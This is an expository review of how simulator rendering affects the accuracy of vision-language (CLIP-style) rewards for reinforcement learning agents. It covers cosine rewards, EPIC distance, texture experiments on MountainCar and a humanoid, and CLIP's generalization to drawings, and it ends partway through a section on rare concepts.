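# How simulator rendering affects the accuracy of vision-language rewards

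## How a vision-language model scores a simulator image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that can score how well an image matches a description or answer questions about the image. Researchers use VLMs to train agents such as robots and game-playing programs. They write the goal as a sentence, and the model scores each image of the agent's situation against it. This score replaces a hand-written scoring rule. VLMs learn mainly from web images and their captions, but the agents mostly train in simulators, whose images may look little like photographs. The scores may therefore be less accurate than they would be for photographs of the same scenes.

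### Agents, rewards and simulators

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually counting distant rewards for less than near ones. The reward is the agent's only specification of the task, so if the reward is wrong, a better learning algorithm will reach the wrong behavior sooner.

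The simplest reward is sparse, meaning it is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write but hard to learn from, because an untrained agent may never reach the goal by chance. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare learning from such a reward to a random walk in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, since almost every small change to the policy leaves the reward at 0. A dense reward also reflects partial progress, for instance by rising as a car climbs toward a summit. Writing a dense reward by hand for a task like kneeling means specifying heights, joint angles and balance. With a VLM, the designer only has to describe the task in a sentence.

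*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator as a physics engine, which computes how robots, objects and contacts change over time, and a platform around it, which adds the scene, the sensors and the rendering (the drawing of images). The same physical state can therefore look very different from one renderer to the next. Rendering does not affect an ordinary reward, which comes straight from the physics engine, but a VLM reward depends entirely on the rendered images.

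### CLIP and the cosine reward

The standard example of a VLM reward uses CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced this model, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers or more, and both kinds of vector are in the same space.

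Training uses large batches, of 32,768 image-caption pairs in the original. The encoders compute a vector for every image and every caption in the batch, and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between each image vector and each caption vector. Minimizing the loss raises the cosines of the true pairs and lowers all the others, so that each image and its own caption match each other better than anything else in the batch. Most of the wrong pairings are easy to rule out. A caption about a kneeling person only has to match its image better than captions about things like soup and sailing boats, and a batch will hardly ever contain two frames of the same robot a tenth of a second apart.

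Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine directly as a reward. Write $\psi(s)$ for the picture that the simulator draws of state $s$, and $l$ for the goal text. The reward is

$$R(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(l)\cdot \text{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(\psi(s))}{\|\text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(l)\|\;\|\text{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(\psi(s))\|}.$$

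This reward is zero-shot, meaning the model gets no further training on the task or the simulator. Newer work often takes the reward from multimodal models such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, which accept images and text and write text. The experimenter asks the model how far the task has progressed and uses the number in its answer as the reward. This reward is calculated differently, but the calculation still involves $\psi$.

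The cosines fall in a narrow range. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions. They never observed a negative cosine and generally found values between about 0 and 0.4. In an invented example on that scale, the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling". A frame of the robot kneeling scores 0.262 and a frame of it crouching scores 0.254, a difference of 0.008, or about half a degree of angle. Suppose the simulator then draws the robot in flat colors on a checkered floor, which lowers the first score by 0.010 and the second by 0.001. Kneeling now scores 0.252 and crouching scores 0.253, so the agent earns more reward by crouching.

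If the flat colors had lowered both scores by the same amount, whether 0.010 or 0.1, the difference between the frames would have stayed at 0.008 and the best policy would have been the same. Low scores on simulator images are therefore harmless unless the error varies from state to state.

A false positive is a high score for a frame that shows a failure. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives slow learning more than missed successes do, based on a proof and experiments in three game-like environments. They found that cosine scores are prone to false positives, and that their agents often did worse with VLM rewards than with a reward for exploration alone.

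### What belongs to the rendering gap

The rendering gap is the loss of reward accuracy that comes from how the simulator draws a scene, with the scene's state and the camera held fixed. Take one model, one goal text, one set of states and some measure of accuracy $A$. Then

$$\text{rendering gap} = A(\psi_{\text{realistic}}) - A(\psi_{\text{simulator}}),$$

where both versions of $\psi$ draw the same states from the same viewpoint. Nobody can photograph a simulated state, so in practice a better rendering stands in for the photograph. *ENACT* (2025), for example, tests GPT-5 mini at several levels of image realism. The condition about the camera matters because a bad viewpoint also costs accuracy. If the robot's body hides its knees, no texture will bring them back.

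Reward errors in simulators have at least three causes, and only one of them is the look of the picture.

- **Style errors** come from an unfamiliar look. The MountainCar task, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, draws the hill without any texture. The hill and the car are ordinary things, drawn in a way that few photographs resemble.
- **Content errors** come from unfamiliar objects. A Minecraft cow consists of boxes. Realistic fur and lighting would leave it a box-shaped animal, which a model that learned about cows from photographs may still fail to match with the word.
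- **Detail errors** come from differences of state that are too small for the model to tell apart. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a humanoid to stand with its arms crossed, and they conjecture that CLIP cannot separate this pose from plain standing with the arms hanging. In a photograph, too, the two poses would differ only in a small patch of the image.

The natural way to test whether rendering style causes an error is to redraw the same state more realistically. If the error shrinks, style caused at least part of it, and it counts toward the rendering gap. The categories can overlap. Boxiness is the shape of the Minecraft cow and also the graphic style of the whole game. Flat shading can hide where a forearm ends and a chest begins, in which case a better rendering would fix what looked like a detail error. So a failure in a crudely rendered simulator is, on its own, weak evidence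 that the rendering caused it.

Like web-trained models, reward models trained on large robot datasets tend to misjudge scenes that have the same meaning but look different, according to *Beyond Pixels* (2026).

The rendering gap differs from the sim-to-real gap, which Wong and colleagues define as a policy's performance in simulation minus its performance on real hardware. They trace the sim-to-real gap to differences in perception and physical interaction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) further separates the mismatch between the two environments from the drop in performance that may follow. The sim-to-real gap concerns how well a policy acts when it moves from simulation to reality, while the rendering gap concerns how well a model that learned mostly from real images grades simulated ones. The rendering gap can therefore matter even if the agent never leaves the simulator or uses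 images. A policy that reads joint angles straight from the physics engine will still learn the wrong thing if its reward comes from a misjudged picture.

### Measures of reward accuracy

The size of the rendering gap depends on the choice of $A$, and researchers have used several measures that do not always agree.

Some measures check only the order of states. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models that grade robot behavior, pairs every successful episode with every failed one and counts how often the successful episode ends with the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. A second measure, value-order correlation, computes the rank correlation between score and time in a recording of a successful attempt. A score that simply rises with time gets full marks on this measure, so *RoboValue* also plays recordings forward and then backward, and a good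 score has to fall during the backward part. A model that does well on one ability may do poorly on another. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.0 for tracking progress but 12.8 for reasoning about failure and recovery.

The most direct way to measure a reward's quality is to train an agent on it and see whether the agent succeeds at the real task, but this takes a lot of compute. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can also make a good reward look bad, if the learning algorithm fails for unrelated reasons, or a bad reward look good. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent passes the test by reaching A, but if A is blocked, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

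A reward model's offline accuracy seems to predict training success reasonably well. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained agents on three simulated manipulation tasks with reward models of varying quality. They found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the resulting agent's performance. However, most of those reward models had already trained on episodes from the same simulator, so the correlation may not hold for zero-shot rewards.

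Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no agent at all, the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It compares two reward functions directly and ignores differences that leave the best policy unchanged, such as adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. The full definition first strips out a kind of bonus that cancels over the course of an episode. Rocamonde and colleagues show that for goal tasks, where the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, this step amounts to subtracting a constant. What remains is

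$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the VLM reward and the true reward over a set of states.

| Correlation $\rho$ | EPIC distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | equivalent to the true reward |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | partial agreement |
| 0 | 0.71 | no linear relation to success |
| −1 | 1 | opposed to the true reward |

The scale is easy to misread. A worthless reward sits at 0.71, so a distance of 0.6 is a poor result.

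For goal tasks, the correlation is the average score of goal states minus the average score of all other states, multiplied by the standard deviation of the true reward and divided by that of the VLM reward. In the kneeling example, the two averages are 0.262 and 0.254. If half of the frames show success and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation is 0.5 × 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.2 and the EPIC distance is 0.63. If only one frame in a hundred shows success, the same averages and about the same standard deviation of scores give a correlation of 0.04 and a distance of 0.69. EPIC distances from different collections of frames are therefore not comparable, and a fair test of rendering has to re-render the same collection.

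Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by training on the substitute reward. *STARC* (2023) argues that this loss should instead be measured relative to the total reward available, and proves that EPIC does not bound the relative loss.

### Why the right maximum is not enough

A reward landscape is a plot of the reward against a state variable, such as a car's position. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted one for MountainCar in its default, untextured form. The reward had "roughly the right maximum", near the summit, but was poorly shaped.

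An agent has only the rewards of the states it has visited to guide it to the goal. Here are two invented landscapes for a hill with five positions, the last of which is the goal. The stability column uses a slightly simplified version of another measure from Liu and colleagues: the net change in the score divided by its total movement up and down, multiplied by the share of the time in which the score changes.

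| | Reward from valley to summit | Summit scores highest | Rank correlation with position | Stability | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumpy | 0.21, 0.23, 0.20, 0.22, 0.26 | yes | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Smooth | 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |

On the bumpy hill, a car at the second position gets less reward if it moves in either direction. It can stay there and collect 0.23 at every step, and it will discover the 0.26 only if random exploration carries it across the dip. On the smooth hill, every step upward increases the reward. Yet the bumpy hill has the better EPIC distance, because the true reward is 0 everywhere below the summit and EPIC counts a steady slope as disagreement with it. An experiment that reported only EPIC could therefore make a helpful rendering change look harmful.

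Bumps like these are expected in a VLM's scores. *Beyond Pixels* points out that VLMs are not trained to give smooth scores across consecutive robot states. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call CLIP-style scores a semantic prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress.

A reward landscape can also be too flat to train a policy quickly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The proof concerns language models that learn from human feedback, so it does not directly cover a simulated car or robot, but it relies on a familiar mechanism, in which the training signal almost vanishes where the scores barely differ.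 Cosine rewards are prone to this problem because their values fall in a narrow band. Multiplying the scores by a large number widens the band but magnifies the errors by the same factor.

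## Experiments that made the simulator look more realistic

The idea that VLM rewards need realistic-looking simulators goes back to Rocamonde and colleagues. They gave two simulated environments more realistic textures and compared agents trained with the old and new images. In MountainCar, the agent learned the task only with the new textures. For a humanoid robot that had to kneel, the new textures raised the success rate from 36% to 91%. However, the old and new images also differed in ways other than realism.

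### MountainCar with and without textures

The car in MountainCar starts in a valley, and its engine is too weak to climb straight up the hill, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. Rocamonde and colleagues compared the standard, untextured drawing with a version that had textures on the mountain and the car, so that the image looked more like "a car at the peak of a mountain". Both versions used the same physics and the same goal text, "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", which was the first text they tried.

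Textures improved the original hill's poorly shaped reward landscape, but only when combined with goal-baseline regularization. With strong regularization, the landscape resembled the slope of the hill. That shape suits the task because a reward that rises with the height of the ground also encourages the car to roll up the opposite slope, which it must do to gain speed.

The training results matched the plots. The agents trained for 3 million steps with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent without textures, but with textures the agents reached 100% success at most regularization strengths. The paper does not list the strengths that failed, so it is unclear whether textures would have been enough without regularization. It also does not report the number of training runs or the EPIC distances for the two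 versions, so the evidence is two plots and a pass-or-fail result.

Rocamonde and colleagues made the result more convincing by removing the rule that ends an episode when the agent succeeds or fails. In the usual version of such tasks, this rule can teach the agent what to do even if the reward is uninformative. For example, in CartPole the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Any positive reward, even a constant one, then teaches the agent to balance, because longer episodes give more total reward. In the modified version of MountainCar, a car that reaches the goal stays there until the time is up.

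The paper's appendix also mentions a positive reward for reaching the goal in MountainCar, but it is not clear whether the agent trained on this reward or it was only used to measure success. If the agent did train on it, the agent was not learning from the CLIP reward alone. But both versions of the hill would have had this extra reward, so it cannot explain why only the textured one worked.

### Goal-baseline regularization

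The CLIP vector of an image reflects everything in it, including colors and background unrelated to the goal. Goal-baseline regularization tries to remove the irrelevant part using a second text, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For MountainCar, the baseline is "a car in the mountain". The direction from the baseline's vector to the goal's vector should capture what changes when the car reaches the peak.

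Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the vectors of the goal text, the baseline text and the image, each scaled to length 1. Let $L$ be the straight line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. Rocamonde and colleagues define the regularized reward as

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2,$$

where $\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line closest to the image vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the regularization, from 0 to 1.

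The formula is easier to read after one more step. The gap between the image vector and the goal vector has a part along the line, of length $d_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, of length $d_\perp$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_\parallel^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\, d_\perp^2\right).$$

When $\alpha = 0$, both parts count in full and the reward equals the ordinary cosine similarity. When $\alpha = 1$, only the position along the line counts. Values in between reduce the influence of $d_\perp$ without removing it.

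Here is an invented example with three positions of the car:

| Position | $d_\parallel^2$ | $d_\perp^2$ | Reward at $\alpha = 0$ | Reward at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Reward at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0.08 | 1.44 | 0.240 | 0.780 | 0.960 |
| Slope | 0.06 | 1.49 | 0.225 | 0.784 | 0.970 |
| Summit | 0.04 | 1.45 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.980 |

The image embedding moves steadily toward the goal along the line, but it is further from the line when the car is on the slope, perhaps because the car is tilted there and fits both texts less well. This produces a dip in the plain cosine reward between the valley and the summit. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the dip is gone. The rewards are also much higher overall, which is harmless.

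Regularization cannot help if the movement along the line is wrong. Suppose the three values of $d_\parallel^2$ were 0.08, 0.09 and 0.04. Then even at $\alpha = 1$ the rewards would be 0.960, 0.955 and 0.980, and the dip would remain. This may be why regularization did not fix the reward for the untextured hill. If so, the textures allowed CLIP to distinguish "in the mountain" from "at the peak", and regularization removed the remaining noise. Rocamonde and colleagues did not measure the two parts separately, so this is only a guess.

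Removing everything outside the line may discard information that matters for the task. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate strengths worked better than either extreme. On the kneeling task, regularization lowered the EPIC distance, mainly for smaller models. It did not help with the three humanoid tasks the agent had failed to master, and strengths above 0.2 made the results worse.

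### The kneeling humanoid

The humanoid robot is simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and its goal text was "a humanoid robot kneeling". After their experience with MountainCar, Rocamonde and colleagues gave the robot and the background more realistic colors. They also replaced the original camera, which moves with the robot and can make some tasks impossible to judge. The new camera stays in place and is angled slightly down at the robot.

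| Textures | Camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| New | Original | 91% |
| New | New | 100% |
| Original | New | not tested |

These numbers come from human ratings, since the simulator has no built-in test for kneeling. A single rater, who was one of the authors, watched 100 trajectories of 100 steps each and recorded whether the robot was kneeling for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the steps. Both knees had to touch the floor, and the robot could not be losing its balance. A trajectory was a success if the robot knelt at least half the time. (A caption in the appendix counts only trajectories above half, so the treatment of exactly 50 steps is uncertain.)

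Rocamonde and colleagues call this protocol "very basic" and possibly biased, and they published videos on their project page so readers could judge for themselves. The videos show the textures, so the rater could see which condition each video came from unless someone redrew them for the rating. Still, kneeling is a fairly obvious posture, and bias alone is unlikely to have produced a difference of 55 percentage points.

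Random variation between trajectories does not explain the difference either, since with 100 trajectories per condition the difference has a standard error of only about 6 points. But that standard error leaves out variation between training runs, which can produce different agents even with the same textures. In the main humanoid experiments, Rocamonde and colleagues trained each task with four random seeds and rated only the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. They do not report how much the success rate varied between seeds, so we can't tell how often training with the original textures would have produced a better or worse agent.

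A success rate may also exaggerate how much the reward improved. When Rocamonde and colleagues tried CLIP models of different sizes on the kneeling task, the EPIC distance improved gradually, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. The new textures may likewise have improved the reward only a little, but enough for the agent to learn. They don't report an EPIC distance for the same states with the original textures, which would have helped to settle this.

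The texture change raised the success rate from 36% to 91% without changing the camera, so it fits the definition of a rendering gap. It is much harder to tell whether the textures mattered more than the camera. Rocamonde and colleagues call the texture change "crucial" and the camera change less critical, but they tested the new camera only after the new textures had raised the success rate to 91%, leaving at most 9 points to gain. If the new camera with the original textures would have reached 90%, either change alone would have been nearly sufficient, and the three published numbers would be the same.

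A large camera effect is plausible. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, tested viewpoints on a similar humanoid without changing its colors. For each of 256 descriptions, such as "headstand", they searched 2.5 million configurations of the robot and a cube for the one with the highest VLM score from the front. The selected configurations scored 0.626 on average from the front but 0.584 from 45 degrees to the left. By comparison, further optimizing the poses raised the average score by only about 0.008, and even increases that small could accompany a visibly different pose.

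Part of that drop comes from the search, which favors scenes that happen to look right from the front. In some of these scenes, the robot seemed to be holding a box that was actually far away. When Cachet and colleagues searched with three cameras at once, the scores hardly depended on the viewpoint. So a single camera can mislead a VLM about a humanoid's pose even if nothing is wrong with the textures.

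The learning algorithm's settings may also have biased the kneeling comparison. Rocamonde and colleagues chose these settings in preliminary experiments on the kneeling task, but they do not mention which textures they used. If they used the new textures, the settings may have suited those better than the original ones.

The texture comparison also covers just one of the eight humanoid tasks. With the new textures and camera, the robot learned five tasks perfectly, but it stood with its hands on its hips in only 64% of trajectories and never stood with its arms crossed or on one leg. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible because the robot's feet are round. The other two poses resemble ordinary standing, and the more realistic textures evidently did not eliminate errors involving such small differences.

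### Realistic or easier to recognize

The MountainCar textures made the image look more like a photograph and also made the hill easier to recognize as a mountain. Rocamonde and colleagues changed both style and content because they wanted the scene to fit the words "car" and "mountain" better. Other textures could separate the two effects. A test could compare a cartoon mountain with rocks and snow, which would be recognizable but not realistic, with a hill covered in a photographic carpet texture, which would look realistic but not like a mountain. If only the cartoon worked, recognizability would be the better explanation.

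The humanoid comparison is better controlled, because the robot had the same shape in both conditions. But new colors can also make the limbs stand out from the floor and from each other. The benefit could therefore have come from better contrast rather than realism, and bright, unnatural colors might have worked just as well.

*BioVLN* (2026), a paper about a simulator of biomedical laboratories, shows that rendering can keep a model from recognizing an object. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was asked to name six laboratory instruments from rendered images. It passed a text-only test on all six. The simulator's default mode leaves out dynamic lighting, which cut the number of distinct colors on each instrument by a factor of three to five. When the researchers corrected the lighting, GPT-4o got better at recognizing the incubator and the centrifuge, but not the refrigerator and the waste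 bin, whose surfaces are almost uniform. The objects had not changed, so the improvement came from the rendering. However, the experiment tested only recognition, and a model can recognize an object and still misjudge how close the object is to a goal state.

The CartPole results suggest that rewards do not always need realistic images. Rocamonde and colleagues used the standard image, an abstract drawing of a pole on a cart, without adding textures. With the goal text "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", the reward was highest when the pole was upright, regardless of regularization strength, and the agents reached 100% success for most strengths. CartPole may be easier for the model than MountainCar because an upright line looks upright in any style, while MountainCar requires the model to recognize a mountain and judge where the car is on it.

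Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that realistic images help because they are closer to the VLM's training images. They did not test this explanation, since they never measured how close the images were to the training data. They also conclude that CLIP rewards work only in environments that are "photorealistic enough for the CLIP visual encoder to interpret correctly". Without an independent measure of photorealism, no result could contradict this. CartPole would count as photorealistic enough because its reward worked, and the untextured MountainCar as too abstract because its reward failed.

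*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of appearance. Its VLM scores short clips of the agent's past, and the agent learns more often from clips with high scores. The scores are not used as rewards. In one experiment, the agent played a grid-based game in which it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers changed only the frames that the VLM saw, leaving the game and the agent's observations the same.

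One altered version swapped the pictures of important objects so that, for example, traps looked like goals. Another replaced the objects with random noise patterns. Both changes slowed learning considerably. With the noise patterns, the agent did no better than with a standard method that selects past experience without a VLM.

The VLM gave useful scores with the game's normal graphics, which are simple icons, because it needed to recognize the objects and icons were enough for that. Misleading images might do more harm if the VLM supplied the reward, because an agent with a bad reward pursues the wrong goal. Sharony and colleagues' agent still learns from the game's true reward, and they always draw at least half of its training examples at random, which limits the damage from bad scores.

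Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *RoboCLIP* that rewarding an agent by how well a video of it matches a text can work only if the environment's appearance is "aligned" with the VLM. They gave this reward at the end of each episode, using a VLM trained on clips of people doing everyday activities, with no robot manipulation. They checked their claim in Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, the reward from the correct description correlated more strongly with the true reward than the rewards from other tasks' descriptions did.

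Agents with these rewards learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button, although the images came from a simulator. The text for the door task was "robot closing black box", presumably because the simulated door looks like a black box. So it may be possible to adapt the text to the image instead of making the image more realistic. However, Sontakke and colleagues did not compare two renderings of the same task, so their results do not show how much the simulated look reduced accuracy.

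### Later tests

No one appears to have directly replicated the texture comparisons in MountainCar and the humanoid. Cachet and colleagues use a humanoid that closely resembles the earlier one and write that VLM scores "clearly" depend on colors and textures, but all their images show the same wood-colored robot on a gray floor with a blue cube. They leave other renderings to future research, including using AI models to make simulated images more realistic.

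*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused the texts for CartPole and MountainCar but left out the humanoid because its success depends on subjective ratings. In Isaac Lab, another robot simulator, the agent failed to learn CartPole from the rewards of a small CLIP model with 86 million parameters, which casts some doubt on how robust the original CartPole success was. Both the model and the simulator differed from those in the original experiment, so it is unclear which caused the failure.

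Koussios and colleagues trained an agent to balance the pole in CartPole without changing how the simulator draws it. While the agent was learning, they also adjusted the CLIP model that supplied its rewards, without showing the model any correct rewards. They trained the model to give similar scores to a frame and its mirror image, since a pole that leans left is as far from upright as one that leans right. They also trained it to give different scores to a frame and its upside-down version.

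So a reward's failure on simulator images does not prove that the images need to be more realistic. A rendering gap could still be a cause, because the adjustment may also have helped the model adapt to the simulator's look.

For MountainCar, Koussios and colleagues pushed the reward to change in proportion to the car's state, and the EPIC distance fell from 0.31 to 0.23. They describe no new textures. The reward was not zero-shot, because they had first trained the model briefly on the true reward to give it a usable starting point. They also found that their method fails if the model cannot interpret the scene at all, which may have been the problem with the untextured hill.

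Some models tolerate considerable changes in appearance. *RARM* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates a robot's progress by comparing its video with a recorded demonstration. The researchers took the video of one successful attempt by a real robot and added glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the image or a tilted perspective. In each case, the estimated progress still rose almost in a straight line. This is a weak test of accuracy, since any score that rises with time would pass it. The altered frames also came from real video, so the result may not carry over to a simulator's flat drawings.

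*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) reports a test that is closer to a change of renderer, though the models it tested control robots rather than reward them. The researchers placed real backgrounds behind simulated scenes and matched the textures of the main objects to real ones. These changes had only a limited effect on the models' performance. Tasks about colors and shapes remained easier than tasks about emotions, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

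Real images do not guarantee a good CLIP reward either. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) used the match between CLIP's vectors for the task text and the current image as a baseline for its own method. Agents with this reward did poorly on three simulated tasks. The CLIP score also failed to follow a robot's progress in images of real-world tasks, so the poor results in simulation may not be due to rendering.

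## What web training data contains and how encoders handle drawings and renderings

Rocamonde and colleagues explain their texture results with three claims: VLMs learn mostly from photographs, simulator images look unlike those photographs, and models are less accurate on images unlike their training data. The last claim is well supported. The argument is weakest where it assumes that images unlike photographs are also unlike the training data, because web data also contains many millions of captioned drawings, cartoons and graphics. In many simulators, unfamiliar objects or training captions that never mention the state in question may reduce accuracy more than the style of the picture does.

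### The original CLIP on drawings and synthetic scenes

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, and on variants of it. For each image, CLIP picked the class name with the highest cosine similarity to the image. It got 76.2% right on the photographs and 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes. It got 88.9% on ImageNet-R, a mix of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, but that test is easier because it has only 200 classes.

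CLIP's accuracy was thus about 16 points lower on drawings than on photographs. A strong classifier trained on ImageNet's labels lost 41 points between the same two tests. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on photographs but fell by 2.8 on sketches and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

CLIP did worse on images that its training data lacked. It recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a simple linear model working on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no similar images. CLIP was better at reading digitally rendered words, which are common on the web, so artificial images can still be familiar to it.

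CLIP also did badly on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes. One of the largest CLIP models counted the objects correctly in 24.3% of scenes, with eight possible answers. It is tempting to blame the rendering, but the same model scored 23.1% at judging the distance to the nearest car in real street photographs, where there were only four possible answers. (A smaller CLIP model got 44.0% on the street photographs, so these scores are erratic.)

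In both cases, the image encoder's features contained more information than text matching revealed. A linear classifier trained on those features reached 57.8% on CLEVR and 64.7% on the street photographs. However, the features came from just before the step that maps the image into the space it shares with text, so a cosine reward may not capture all of this information.

### How much of the web is photographs

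OpenAI has not released the image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms, mostly words and article titles from Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. They describe no step that favors photographs over drawings or renderings.

More is known about LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, used a version with near-duplicates removed, which has 200 million images. They labeled 19,000 random images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. The classifiers labeled 61% of the images natural, 14% renditions and 25% ambiguous. The hand labels were about 49% natural, 26% renditions and 25% ambiguous. By either count, the collection has tens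 of millions of renditions. The classifiers labeled only about 1% of ImageNet's training set as renditions.

Images are labeled natural if they keep fine texture, which includes high-quality computer renders as well as photographs. Images with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches and graphics, are labeled renditions. A photorealistic simulator would probably be labeled natural, while the untextured MountainCar would be labeled a rendition, like millions of captioned pictures from the web. Running simulator frames through such a classifier would give the texture experiments an independent measure of realism, which they lacked.

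### Training CLIP without drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much CLIP depends on the renditions in its training data. They built one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions, using only images that their classifiers labeled with especially high confidence. They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of the two sets and measured how well each model recognized objects. They removed images of the wrong style from the tests.

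| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition tests, a model trained only on natural images, with no renditions, was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on the same number of random web images. This ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

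This is strong evidence that CLIP is less accurate on styles missing from its training data. But it weakens the case against stylized simulators, since random web images already contained enough renditions for the model to do well on them. The two columns come from different tests, so they do not show that renditions are as easy as photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only the "illusion" of generalizing to new styles, because the training data already contained those styles. That matters for understanding how CLIP learns, but a model that has already seen many cartoons is fine for providing rewards in a cartoon-like simulator. Prior exposure to drawings would also fit the success of CartPole's plain drawing.

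The experiment's two image sets probably differ in objects as well as style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this, so some of the benefit of renditions could have come from objects that are rare in photographs.

### A familiar style with unfamiliar objects

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of image style from that of object class. They trained CLIP models on photographs of every test class, varied which drawings they added to the training data, and tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

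| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that included the tested classes | 44.3% |

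Training on a variety of styles helped even without sketches. Adding sketches of other classes did not help and may have hurt slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, assuming that any sketch must show one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they used sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, this shortcut no longer produced wrong answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

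Transfer failed almost completely for Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles. The CLIP model recognized 50.7% of doodles from classes that its training data included as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes that it included only as photographs and other kinds of pictures. Doodles shared fewer neurons with the other styles, which may be why learning from photographs did not transfer to them. The problem may extend beyond CLIP, since *O3SLM* (2025) reports that large multimodal models also fail on sketches.

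A model may fail to recognize an object in a particular style even if it was trained on both separately. For example, training on many screenshots from a game and many photographs of cows may not be enough for a model to recognize the game's cows, which is one possible reason for CLIP's trouble with Minecraft animals. It is hard to predict whether a given simulator will be like clip art, where some knowledge transfers, or like Quickdraw. MountainCar's bare curve of a hill looks closer to a Quickdraw doodle, but this would need to be tested.

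### Rare objects

Some objects are hard for CLIP in any style because they seldom appear in its data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in web training sets. A concept counted only if it was in both the image and the caption. Across CLIP models and training sets, accuracy followed the logarithm of the count:

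$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training examples}),$$

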